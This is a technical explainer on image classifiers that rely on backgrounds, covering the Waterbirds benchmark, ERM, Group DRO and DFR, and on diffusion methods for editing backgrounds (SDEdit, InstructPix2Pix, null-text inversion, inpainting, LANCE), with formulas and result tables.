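# Editing image backgrounds with diffusion models to break spurious correlations

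## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on the background?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled pictures. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers match the labels. The labels name an object but do not mark where it is, so the network can learn to use anything in the picture that helps predict the label, including the background.

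*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases of classifiers relying on the background. Networks that recognise cows on grass fail when the cow stands on a beach, and a network can label a picture of empty green hills "herd of grazing sheep". A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training scans, but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates of the disease than others.

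Since about 2023, researchers have tried to address a classifier's reliance on the background by editing the backgrounds of images. Text-to-image diffusion models can redraw an existing photograph from a written description, so that a cow on grass becomes a cow on a beach and the label stays correct. Researchers use the edited images either to test a classifier for this reliance or to train it to rely less on the background. Whether this works better than simpler methods depends a good deal on how reliance is measured, which requires a few definitions.

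The context of an image is everything in it except the labelled object, including the background, weather, lighting and nearby objects. A spurious correlation is a link between context and label that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. Such a link can reflect a real pattern. For example, cows do spend their time on grass, but being on grass doesn't make an animal a cow.

### The Waterbirds benchmark

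Most work on the problem reports results on Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) so that they could control the correlation. They took bird photographs that came with a pixel-by-pixel outline of each bird, cut out the birds and pasted them onto photographs of other places. They classed species such as gulls, pelicans and mallards as waterbirds and all the rest as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, with the remaining 5% of each on the opposite scene.

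A group is the set of images that share one label and one context, so Waterbirds has four. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the sizes in the training set:

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
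| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, meaning groups that break the spurious correlation and are rare or absent in training. (The same four numbers also circulate in the wrong order. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, attach the 3,498 to waterbirds on water, which cannot be squared with the 56 waterbirds on land that Sagawa and colleagues count.)

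The last column of the table describes a hypothetical classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the scene is water and "landbird" whenever it is forest. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. It would also score 95% on a test set with the same mixture of groups, so its reliance on the background would go unnoticed. Sagawa and colleagues therefore built a test set in which half the birds in each class appear on land and half on water. The background-only classifier scores 50% on it, the same as guessing at random between the two labels.

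Even 50% makes the classifier look better than it is, because it averages two groups on which the classifier is always right with two on which it is always wrong. Worst-group accuracy, the main metric in most of this literature, is the accuracy on the group where a classifier does worst, and here it is 0%.

Some papers instead report class-balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each class. This corrects for class imbalance but not for differences in accuracy between groups within a class. A classifier that always answers "landbird" gets 77% of the Waterbirds training images right because landbirds are more common, but its class-balanced accuracy is only 50%. The background-only classifier gets 95% of the landbirds and 95% of the waterbirds in the training set right, so its class-balanced accuracy there is also 95%.

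Average accuracy on Waterbirds needs even more care. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the *training* set, so the background-only classifier scores 95% even on the balanced test set. A weighted average in the mid-nineties is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything about birds. Roder and Schweighofer report unweighted test accuracy, so the "average" columns of two papers may measure different things.

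Real networks rely partly on the bird and partly on the scene. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and trained it further on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its (weighted) average accuracy was 97.3%, and its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. Worst-group accuracy varies a lot with the training settings. In the same paper it was 6.7% after a single pass through the training data and 63.7% after a broader search over settings, while Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9% from ordinary training of the same type of network. If a method is reported to beat ordinary training by ten points, some of that gain may come from the settings used for the ordinary training.

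### Why ordinary training settles on the scene

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the weights θ that make the average error on the training set as small as possible. Sorting the images by group shows what that average contains:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure answers) on group $g$, and $n_g/n$ is the group's share of the training images. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2% in the sum. A rule based only on the background misclassifies 240 of the 4,795 images, so a network that has learned this rule can lower its average loss only a little further.

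The bird would predict the label better than the scene does, but the network relies on the scene because it is easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to several parts of the learning procedure. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, favours simple functions over complicated ones. Water and forest are easier to tell apart because they differ in colour and texture over most of the picture, whereas a gull and a crow differ in details of a shape that may fill a small part of it.

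In a toy example, they also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, in pictures where the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it dropped to random guessing on pictures where position no longer went with shape. The people who made the pictures knew that "star" meant a shape, but nothing in the training pictures showed whether it meant a shape or a position.

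Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of the exceptions by training a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different strengths of correlation. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when birds were spread evenly over the scenes, 73.8% with the usual 95% correlation, and 38.4% with no exceptions at all. On birds against a plain grey background, all three networks scored about 94%. So even the network trained without any waterbirds on land could recognise waterbirds when the background wasn't misleading. It had features for both the bird and the scene, but its final layer, which combines the features into a label, gave the scene too much weight.

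The bird features may have come from ImageNet, which contains plenty of birds, rather than from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues partly addressed this concern by training networks from scratch on two-part images, with an easy handwritten digit on top and a harder picture below that the network was meant to classify. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal features could still identify the lower picture when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It could not do so for cars and trucks unless the training data included a few images in which the digit didn't match the label. So networks that rely on a shortcut often still learn the features needed for the real task, but not when the shortcut is perfect and the real task is much harder.

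A network that relies on the background can still fit the exceptions in its training data. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinarily trained network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but misclassified 40% of its worst group at test time. It most likely fitted the exceptions one by one, in ways that did not carry over to new birds. When the researchers prevented this kind of fitting with a heavy penalty on large weights, ordinary training reached only 35.7% accuracy on the worst training group, while average training accuracy stayed at 97.6%.

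More data does not reliably fix this, because a bigger collection of photographs taken in the usual places repeats the usual correlations, as Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020. Roder and Schweighofer more recently tested this with Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures and had no special training on the task. When told to ignore the background, it classified 86.5% of the Waterbirds test images correctly, but only 70.6% of those in the group it did worst on.

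A classifier that relies on the background is also a small, measurable case of a trained system learning a proxy for what its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes systems that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal there, even though all their training feedback was correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. The paper proves that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rarer in training than the margin of error that training tolerates, a mouse that always heads for the corner can pass as near-optimal. It likens this to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut is in the goal. In Waterbirds, both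 the intended rule and the proxy are known, so we can count the images on which they disagree.

### Remedies that do without a generative model

Several other remedies need fewer resources than editing backgrounds with a diffusion model. They differ mainly in how much information they need about each image's context. An annotation of that context is called a group label, because the context and the class together determine the image's group.

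Plain augmentation needs no such knowledge. It varies the training images in ways that keep the label valid, such as flipping them, cropping them, changing their colours or mixing two of them. Mixup blends two whole images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle of one into the other. A flipped photo of a gull over the sea still shows a gull over the sea, so most of these changes leave the spurious correlation in place.

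Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, replaces the average in the formula above with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and scales each update of the network by the weight of the image's group. It needs a group label for every training image. It also needs strong regularisation (a heavy penalty on large network weights, or stopping training early), because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so the highest group loss is as uninformative as the average.

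Deep feature reweighting (DFR) builds on the grey-background experiment. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with one fitted to a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The rest of the network stays fixed, so this second step is a logistic regression that takes minutes. For Waterbirds, they draw the balanced set from the validation data, which researchers hold back for choosing settings, so DFR needs group labels only there.

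That validation set is a luxury. Sagawa and colleagues spread its birds evenly over land and water, and they warn that in a typical application it would be as skewed as the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues add that virtually every method in the field uses group-labelled images to choose its settings, including methods that claim to train without them. And where no photographs of a minority group exist, Group DRO has no loss to give weight to and DFR cannot assemble its balanced set. Roder and Schweighofer ran this case by deleting both minority groups from the Waterbirds training set, and the accuracy of both methods collapsed. Newly made images have the most to offer here, since they can fill a group that is empty. (Versions of Waterbirds multiply for this reason, and ALIA, one of the best-known editing methods, uses a reduced version of its own.)

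### Other data sets

Cut-out birds on pasted scenery are an artificial test, and five other collections recur in the experiments.

- MetaShift sorts ordinary photographs by what surrounds the object; its usual task is to tell cats from dogs when most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors. The fault is milder here: in the comparison that Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, print, ordinary training loses about 9 points between the average and the worst group, against 15 on Waterbirds.
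- NICO++ contains photographs of everyday objects and animals in named contexts, such as grass, water or dim light.
- Spawrious shows four breeds of dog against six kinds of scenery, and all of its pictures come from a text-to-image diffusion model.
- iWildCam consists of photographs from automatic cameras in the wild, and its test images come from cameras at places that the training set does not cover.
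- Hard ImageNet takes fifteen ImageNet classes, among them balance beams and dog sleds, whose surroundings give the answer away, and adds outlines of the objects.

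## How does a diffusion model change the scene and keep the object?

To fill an empty group with edited images, a researcher needs a tool that can replace the sea behind a gull with a bamboo forest while keeping the gull. Text-to-image diffusion models can easily generate the forest, but keeping the gull is harder because nothing in such a model separates the labelled object in a photograph from its context. Four editing methods are in common use. All of them add noise to a picture and then remove it, but they protect the object in different ways.

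### Noising and denoising

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version that most later work follows. They define a sequence of 1,000 steps, each of which mixes a little more random noise into a training image, until almost nothing of the image remains. There is no need to go through the steps one by one, because a formula gives the noised image at any step $t$ directly:

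$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image and $\epsilon$ is noise, a separate random number from a normal distribution for every pixel value. The product $\bar\alpha_t = (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_t)$ falls from nearly 1 at the start to nearly 0 at step 1,000. Each $\beta_s$ is the variance of the noise that step $s$ adds. The model's designer fixes these values, called the noise schedule, in advance.

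In training, the computer picks an image, a step and some noise at random, builds $x_t$ and has the network $\epsilon_\theta$ predict the noise from it. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\;\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2$$

A network that can predict the noise can also estimate the clean image, since the first formula rearranges to

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

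When $x_t$ is mostly noise, many different pictures could have produced it, and the best single guess, $\hat x_0$, is a blurry average of them. The sampler therefore moves only slightly towards $\hat x_0$, which gives a slightly less noisy image $x_{t-1}$, and runs the network again. Repeating this from pure noise down to step 0 produces a new picture. The early steps settle the layout and broad colours, and the late ones fill in detail.

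Stable Diffusion, the open model behind most of the work on classifiers, does all this on a compressed version of the picture. An encoder network turns the photograph into a small grid of numbers (the latent), the diffusion model works on the grid, and a decoder turns the grid back into pixels (Alimisis, Mademlis and colleagues, 2024, *Advances in Diffusion Models for Image Data Augmentation*). This saves a great deal of computation, but the decoder returns the original only approximately, so fine detail can be degraded even without any editing.

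### Steering with words

To make the model draw what a prompt describes, a text encoder such as CLIP (a network trained to match pictures with captions) converts the prompt into a list of vectors. The denoising network uses these vectors at every step to help predict the noise.

On its own this steers the picture only loosely. The usual way to strengthen it is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the conditioning information (the prompt, in a text-to-image model) for a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt $c$ and with an empty one, $\varnothing$. When it generates a picture, the sampler computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

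$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the formula gives the plain prediction for the prompt. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, lists a default of 7.5. Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight $w$ that equals $s-1$, so the same number can mean different settings in different papers.

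Stronger guidance makes the generated images less varied. In a toy case with three classes of points in a plane, Ho and Salimans show that it moves each class away from the other two and squeezes most of it into a smaller region. A high guidance scale will therefore produce a clearly recognizable bamboo forest, but the forests behind a hundred different birds will look more alike than a hundred real ones.

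### SDEdit: noise the photograph, then redraw it

The simplest way to edit a real photograph is to start the denoising partway. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to an input picture up to an intermediate step, then lets the model denoise it from there. Its inputs were crude (coloured strokes, or faces with patches copied from other faces), and it used no text prompts. Later software added the prompt, usually under the name "image-to-image", and that version works as follows.

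1. Choose an edit strength between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply it by the total number of steps to find $t$, and noise the photograph to that level with the first formula above.
3. Denoise from step $t$ to step 0 under a prompt for the new scene, such as "a photo of a gull in a bamboo forest".

The gull's only protection is whatever signal from the photograph is still there at step $t$. How much that is depends on the strength and on the noise schedule. Suppose the sampler would take 50 steps to make a picture from scratch. MindSpore Lab, in its guide to a port of the Diffusers library, explains that a strength of 0.8 then means 40 steps of noise and 40 of denoising, so strengths of 0.3 and 0.6 mean 15 and 30. For the signal, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, give the schedule of Stable Diffusion:

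$$\beta_t = \Big(\sqrt{0.00085}\,(1-i) + \sqrt{0.012}\;i\Big)^2, \qquad i = \frac{t-1}{999}$$

The middle columns of this table come from multiplying out the $\bar\alpha_t$ values. The last column repeats the calculation for the schedule of Ho and colleagues, in which $\beta$ rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02.

| Strength | Denoising steps | Weight on the photograph | Weight on the noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | Weight on the photograph, Ho and colleagues' schedule |
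|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The two weights don't add up to 1, because it is their squares that do. The signal-to-noise ratio is the square of the first divided by the square of the second. Doubling the strength from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts that ratio by a factor of about 7.5, so the setting is far from linear in its effect. It also doesn't carry over between models. At a strength of 0.6, Ho and colleagues' schedule keeps less of the photograph than Stable Diffusion's does at 0.8. (Real software departs from the table by a little. Lin and colleagues found that common samplers skip the last noise level, and with their spacing a strength of 0.3 starts from step 281 instead of 300.)

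Even at a strength of 1, Stable Diffusion's noise schedule keeps a trace of the photograph, with a weight of 0.07, so Hugging Face's manual is nearly right to describe this setting as essentially ignoring the input. Noise hides fine detail before it hides broad areas of colour, and Lin and colleagues found that the information remaining at the last step is the coarsest in the picture, such as the average of each colour channel.

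This makes it hard to replace a background without damaging the object. The sea behind a gull is a broad area of blue, while the marks that tell one gull from another are small. By Lin and colleagues' reasoning, raising the strength will erase those marks well before it erases the blue.

Meng and colleagues measured a related trade-off on stroke paintings. With a higher starting step the output looked more realistic but moved further from the input, and they found that starting points between 0.3 and 0.6 of the way worked well for reasonable inputs. They also prove a limit on how far the output can move. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

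$$\big\|x^{\text{in}} - x^{\text{out}}\big\|^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2\Big(C\sigma^2 + d + 2\sqrt{-d\log\delta} - 2\log\delta\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise they added, $d$ is the number of values in the image and $C$ is a cap on the squared size of the network's output. The limit rises with the noise, as one would expect. But it applies to the image as a whole, so the theorem permits an edit in which all of the change lands on the bird and none on the sea.

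The range of 0.3 to 0.6 also needs some care, because noise serves a different purpose in a photograph than in a stroke painting. A stroke painting needs enough noise to hide the strokes. A photograph is already realistic, and the noise lets the model replace its scene with the one in the prompt. In a later comparison, *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) reports that SDEdit did reasonably well when the content stayed the same and only the style changed. It had trouble preserving identity and isolating individual objects, especially when the desired change was large. Moving an animal to another habitat is a large change, so SDEdit may have the same trouble there.

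### Instruction editing

*Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) describes InstructPix2Pix as the first method that learned to edit images from human instructions. The user supplies a photograph and an instruction like "change the background to a city", and doesn't have to describe the rest of the picture.

Training such a model takes pairs of pictures from before and after an edit. Hardly any exist, so Brooks and colleagues generated them. They wrote instructions and new captions for 700 existing image captions and used these to fine-tune GPT-3, a language model, which then produced 454,445 more examples. For each one, Stable Diffusion generated the "before" and "after" pictures from the two captions, using Prompt-to-Prompt, a technique that keeps the pictures alike. The researchers generated 100 pairs per example and kept those in which the change between the pictures best matched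 the change between the captions, as measured by CLIP. Then they trained a copy of Stable Diffusion to produce the "after" picture from the "before" picture and the instruction.

The resulting model takes in a clean copy of the photograph at every denoising step, in addition to the noisy image it is working on. This is what protects the object. The photograph does not have to survive under the noise, as it does in SDEdit, because the network can always consult the original. Two guidance scales set how closely the output follows each input:

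$$\begin{aligned}\tilde\epsilon = \;& \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\\ &+ s_I\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\big]\\ &+ s_T\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,c_T) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)\big]\end{aligned}$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $c_I$ the photograph and $c_T$ the instruction. The first bracket is the difference the photograph makes to the prediction, and the second is the further difference the instruction makes. Raising $s_I$ keeps the output closer to the photograph, and raising $s_T$ strengthens the edit. Brooks and colleagues got their best results with $s_I$ between 1 and 1.5 and $s_T$ between 5 and 10, but they adjusted both by hand for each picture.

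The InstructPix2Pix paper also compares its model with SDEdit over a range of settings, including SDEdit strengths from 0.3 to 0.9. It measures the CLIP similarity between the input and output images, and how well the change in the image agrees with the change in the caption. For the same amount of edit, InstructPix2Pix stayed notably closer to the input.

That is good evidence that it is the better general editor, but weaker evidence that it preserves labels. CLIP similarity is a single number for the whole picture, so an edit that keeps the gull and replaces the sea should lower it, possibly by more than an edit that keeps the sea and spoils the gull.

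The method does not specify which object to preserve, and the failures that Brooks and colleagues show reflect this. The model sometimes changes far more than the instruction called for, and sometimes cannot isolate the object that the instruction names. It also picks up associations from its training data. When instructed to make people look like doctors or flight attendants, it reproduced links between profession and gender. This is a concern for background editing because a model that has learned such links has probably also learned which birds appear in which scenery, and may change the bird to match the new background.

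Some changes outside the instruction are welcome. When Brooks and colleagues used their model to add a city skyline to a landscape, it also added the skyline's reflection to the lake. Pasting a cut-out onto a new background does not make adjustments like this.

Several successors try to reduce stray changes. FoI, also described in the survey, uses the regions that InstructPix2Pix already implicitly links to an instruction, and confines each instruction to its own region. Newer editors, such as FLUX.1 Kontext from Black Forest Labs (2025), also take a picture and a written instruction.

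Research on classifiers has been slow to adopt newer image editors. In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare methods for making training images, and they ran most of their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 because most recent studies use it. They single out three editing techniques, SDEdit, InstructPix2Pix and DDIM inversion, the newest of which dates from 2022. Much of the evidence on whether an edited bird keeps its species therefore comes from older editors, and newer ones may well do better.

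### Inversion with attention control

SDEdit adds random noise, which destroys information in the photograph. An alternative is to look for the noise from which the model would have generated that photograph. Starting from that noise, the model can generate the photograph again, and a small change to the prompt should produce a small change in the picture.

The search depends on a sampler called DDIM, which adds no fresh randomness on the way down, so that the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. In the formula that Alimisis and colleagues review, with the random term set to zero, one step is

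$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

DDIM inversion runs this backwards. It starts from the photograph, estimates the noise, and uses the estimate to step *up* to the next noise level:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

An exact reversal would need the network's prediction at $x_{t+1}$, which is not yet available, so the method uses the prediction at $x_t$, which differs only slightly between neighbouring steps. The resulting errors stay small at a guidance scale of 1, but an edit needs strong guidance to produce the new scene, and a scale of 7.5 magnifies them. The redrawn photograph then drifts away from the real one, even with the original prompt.

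Null-text inversion, which Ron Mokady, Amir Hertz and others proposed in 2022, corrects the drift. The procedure first inverts the photograph at a guidance scale of 1 and stores every intermediate result, $z^*_0, z^*_1, \dots, z^*_T$, as a path to follow. Then it comes back down with strong guidance. At each step it adjusts the vectors that stand for the *empty* prompt until the guided step lands where the stored path says it should:

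$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\; \big\|\, z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,\, \varnothing_t,\, c)\,\big\|^2$$

In this objective, $\bar z_t$ is the point the procedure has reached so far, $c$ is a caption of the original photograph, and $z_{t-1}(\cdot)$ is the result of one guided DDIM step. The guidance formula subtracts the empty-prompt prediction at every step, so changing the empty prompt is enough to steer the path. The network's weights and the caption stay fixed, which matters because the edit will be made through the caption.

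The edit usually uses Prompt-to-Prompt, a technique by Hertz and colleagues that Brooks and colleagues used to make their training pairs. It addresses the problem that text-to-image models don't always produce similar pictures from similar prompts. For example, Brooks and colleagues point out that "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat" can produce very different cats.

Prompt-to-Prompt works inside cross-attention, the part of the network where the picture takes in the prompt. For every location in the picture the network computes a weight for every word, and then mixes the words' vectors in those proportions:

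$$M = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = MV$$

$Q$ comes from the picture, $K$ and $V$ come from the words, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The column of $M$ for the word "gull" is in effect a map of where the gull is. To change "a gull over the sea" to "a gull over the forest", Prompt-to-Prompt stores the maps from the run that redraws the photograph and reuses them in the run with the new prompt. The word "gull" then acts on the same places as before, and "forest" acts on the places where "sea" did.

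To preserve the object, the method uses inversion, which supplies a starting point from which the photograph can be recovered, and stored maps, which keep the object's position and rough outline. The gull's plumage can still change, because the maps are coarse and the model generates the gull's pixels again in a new denoising run, where the surroundings influence every part of the picture. The method also needs a caption that names both the object and the context. If the caption doesn't mention the boat next to the gull, there is no word to change in order to replace the boat.

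The fraction of denoising steps that reuse the stored maps is a setting much like SDEdit's strength. Reusing them in most steps preserves the old layout, including that of the background, while reusing them in only a few steps loses the object as well. Brooks and colleagues could not find a way to choose the right fraction from the captions alone, so they generated 100 image pairs for each example, with random fractions between 0.1 and 0.9, and sorted them afterwards.

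Null-text inversion also runs a separate optimisation for every photograph, whereas InstructPix2Pix edits an image in seconds. The difference in speed matters when editing a large training set, but hardly at all for a few hundred test images.

### Inpainting around a mask

Inpainting regenerates only a chosen region of an image. Changing a background this way requires a mask that marks each pixel as object or context. The bird photographs used to build Waterbirds and the images in Hard ImageNet come with masks. For other datasets, a segmentation network has to produce them.

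Meng and colleagues mention a masked variant of SDEdit in which selected parts of the output stay identical to the input. In the common form of this idea, the sampler overwrites the object after every denoising step with the original object at the matching noise level:

$$x_t \;\leftarrow\; m \odot \big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon\big) \;+\; (1-m)\odot x_t$$

The mask $m$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The model can change only the context, but it receives the whole picture at every step, so the forest it generates may fit the gull in front of it. Other inpainting models receive the mask as an extra input and learn during training to fill in the missing region. With a latent model, the decoder can still alter the object slightly, and the usual fix is to copy the object's original pixels back in at the end.

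This is by far the strongest protection of the four. It is also the only one that allows a strength of 1 for the background without directly affecting the object. *Differential Diffusion* describes ordinary editing as applying a single strength to the entire image, and inpainting as dividing the image into a region that changes and one that doesn't. The paper's own method lets each part of the image have its own strength, so the change can taper off near the object instead of stopping at a line.

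Most problems start at the edge of the object mask. If the mask is slightly too large, a rim of sea remains around the gull, and if it is too small, the model repaints the wing tips. The model may also extend the object beyond the mask, giving the gull a longer tail, or add a second bird to the forest.

No mask can remove context that is part of the object's own appearance. For example, a photo of a swimming duck shows only the part above the waterline. If the duck is cut out and placed on a forest floor, its legs are missing, and its shape still shows that it was in water. Its underside may also keep the bluish light of the lake.

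A light pass of SDEdit over the finished picture can soften such seams. Meng and colleagues tried something similar on faces with patches pasted in from other faces. Human judges found SDEdit's results more realistic than those of two classical blending methods about 75% of the time. SDEdit also changed the area outside the patches less, scoring 0.03 on a scale of perceptual difference where 0 means no change, compared with 0.05 and 0.09 for the blending methods. The drawback is that the pass also adds noise to the object that the mask was there to protect.

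### Weak edits and strong edits

Each method has a setting that controls how much the image changes: the starting step in SDEdit, the balance of two guidance scales in InstructPix2Pix, the share of steps that use stored attention maps in Prompt-to-Prompt, and the reach of the mask in inpainting. If the edit is too weak, the gull stays intact but still has sea behind it, perhaps with a few bamboo stalks along the edge. If the researcher files this picture under "waterbirds on land", the classifier learns nothing new from it and may even link water and waterbirds more strongly. If the edit is too strong, the forest is convincing, but the gull has been replaced by some other bird that is still labeled "gull".

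The narrower the classes, the less an edit can change the object before its label becomes wrong. Waterbirds has only two classes, so an edit that turns a herring gull into a different gull leaves the label correct. In a data set with a class for each species, the same edit produces a mislabelled image. Li and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion draws common things such as an airplane or a cat well, but often fails with narrow categories such as the sage thrasher, a species of bird. When the noise has wiped out the details of a sage thrasher, the model has to fill them in from what it learned in training, which includes little about that species. One response is to fine-tune the model on the data set's training photographs first, as DA-Fusion does by learning a new "word" for each class. Li and colleagues caution that with little data this can lead to overfitting and less varied images.

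No single noise strength suits a whole data set. A bird that fills the frame survives noise that would erase a small one in the distance, and turning a beach into a desert takes less noise than turning it into a forest. Meng and colleagues suggest finding a good starting point on one randomly chosen image and using it for the rest. They report that this works well for their stroke paintings, which resemble each other much more than the photographs in a typical training set do. Brooks and colleagues, working with varied pictures, tuned by hand or generated many candidates and threw most of them away. Hand-tuning is impractical for thousands of images, and discarding bad edits requires an automatic check that can tell a damaged gull from an intact one. An image classifier is the obvious choice, but it may itself rely on the background.

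## Can edited test images show what a classifier depends on?

Researchers test a classifier by changing the context of a photograph, keeping the object, and running the classifier on both versions. If it gets the original right and the edited version wrong, it was presumably relying on the context. This conclusion holds only if the edit changed the context and left the object alone, and diffusion models do not reliably do either.

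### How LANCE makes its test images

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates the whole procedure, so nobody has to decide in advance which contexts to try. It describes a photograph in text, changes the text, and edits the photograph to match.

1. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model rewrites the caption, changing one factor: the subject of the sentence, its object, the background (including the weather), an adjective, or the domain, such as "a painting of" instead of "a photo of". The model is LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on about 600 rewrites that GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced.
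3. A text check discards a rewrite if the new words are too close in meaning to the label, since turning "dog" into "cat" would change the answer. It also discards rewrites that are too close to the words they replace.
4. Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to fit the new caption, using null-text inversion and Prompt-to-Prompt. The program tries several settings for how much of the original layout to keep.
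5. An image check discards edits that do not match the change in the caption.

The image check uses CLIP, which turns both pictures and text into vectors. It compares the direction in which the picture moved with the direction in which the caption moved:

$$\frac{\big(E_I(x') - E_I(x)\big)\cdot\big(E_T(c') - E_T(c)\big)}{\big\|E_I(x') - E_I(x)\big\|\;\big\|E_T(c') - E_T(c)\big\|}$$

Here $x$ and $c$ are the original picture and caption, $x'$ and $c'$ are the edited ones, and $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The program keeps edits that score above 0.2. The paper prints the score as 1 minus this fraction, which is probably a mistake because it would favour edits that go in the wrong direction. The edited picture must also be closer to the new caption than to the old one.

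Some of the five factors involve more than context. An adjective edit can recolour the labelled object, and a domain edit turns the whole picture into a sculpture or a sketch. Background edits change only the context if they work as intended. Subject and object edits usually do too, because they change things the caption mentions other than the labelled object, such as the breed of the dogs pulling a dog sled.

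### The drop in accuracy

Prabhu and colleagues ran LANCE on the fifteen Hard ImageNet classes, producing 781 edited images from 50 photographs per class. They also made two control sets. For one, they inverted and redrew the photographs in the same way but left the captions unchanged. For the other, they replaced a random word in each caption with one from a second language model.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
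|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.42% | 56.25% |
| Redrawn, caption unchanged | 79.86% | 85.42% | 85.24% | 55.90% |
| Random word changed | 78.81% | 81.91% | 85.79% | 50.13% |
| LANCE | 74.01% | 79.00% | 81.18% | 48.27% |

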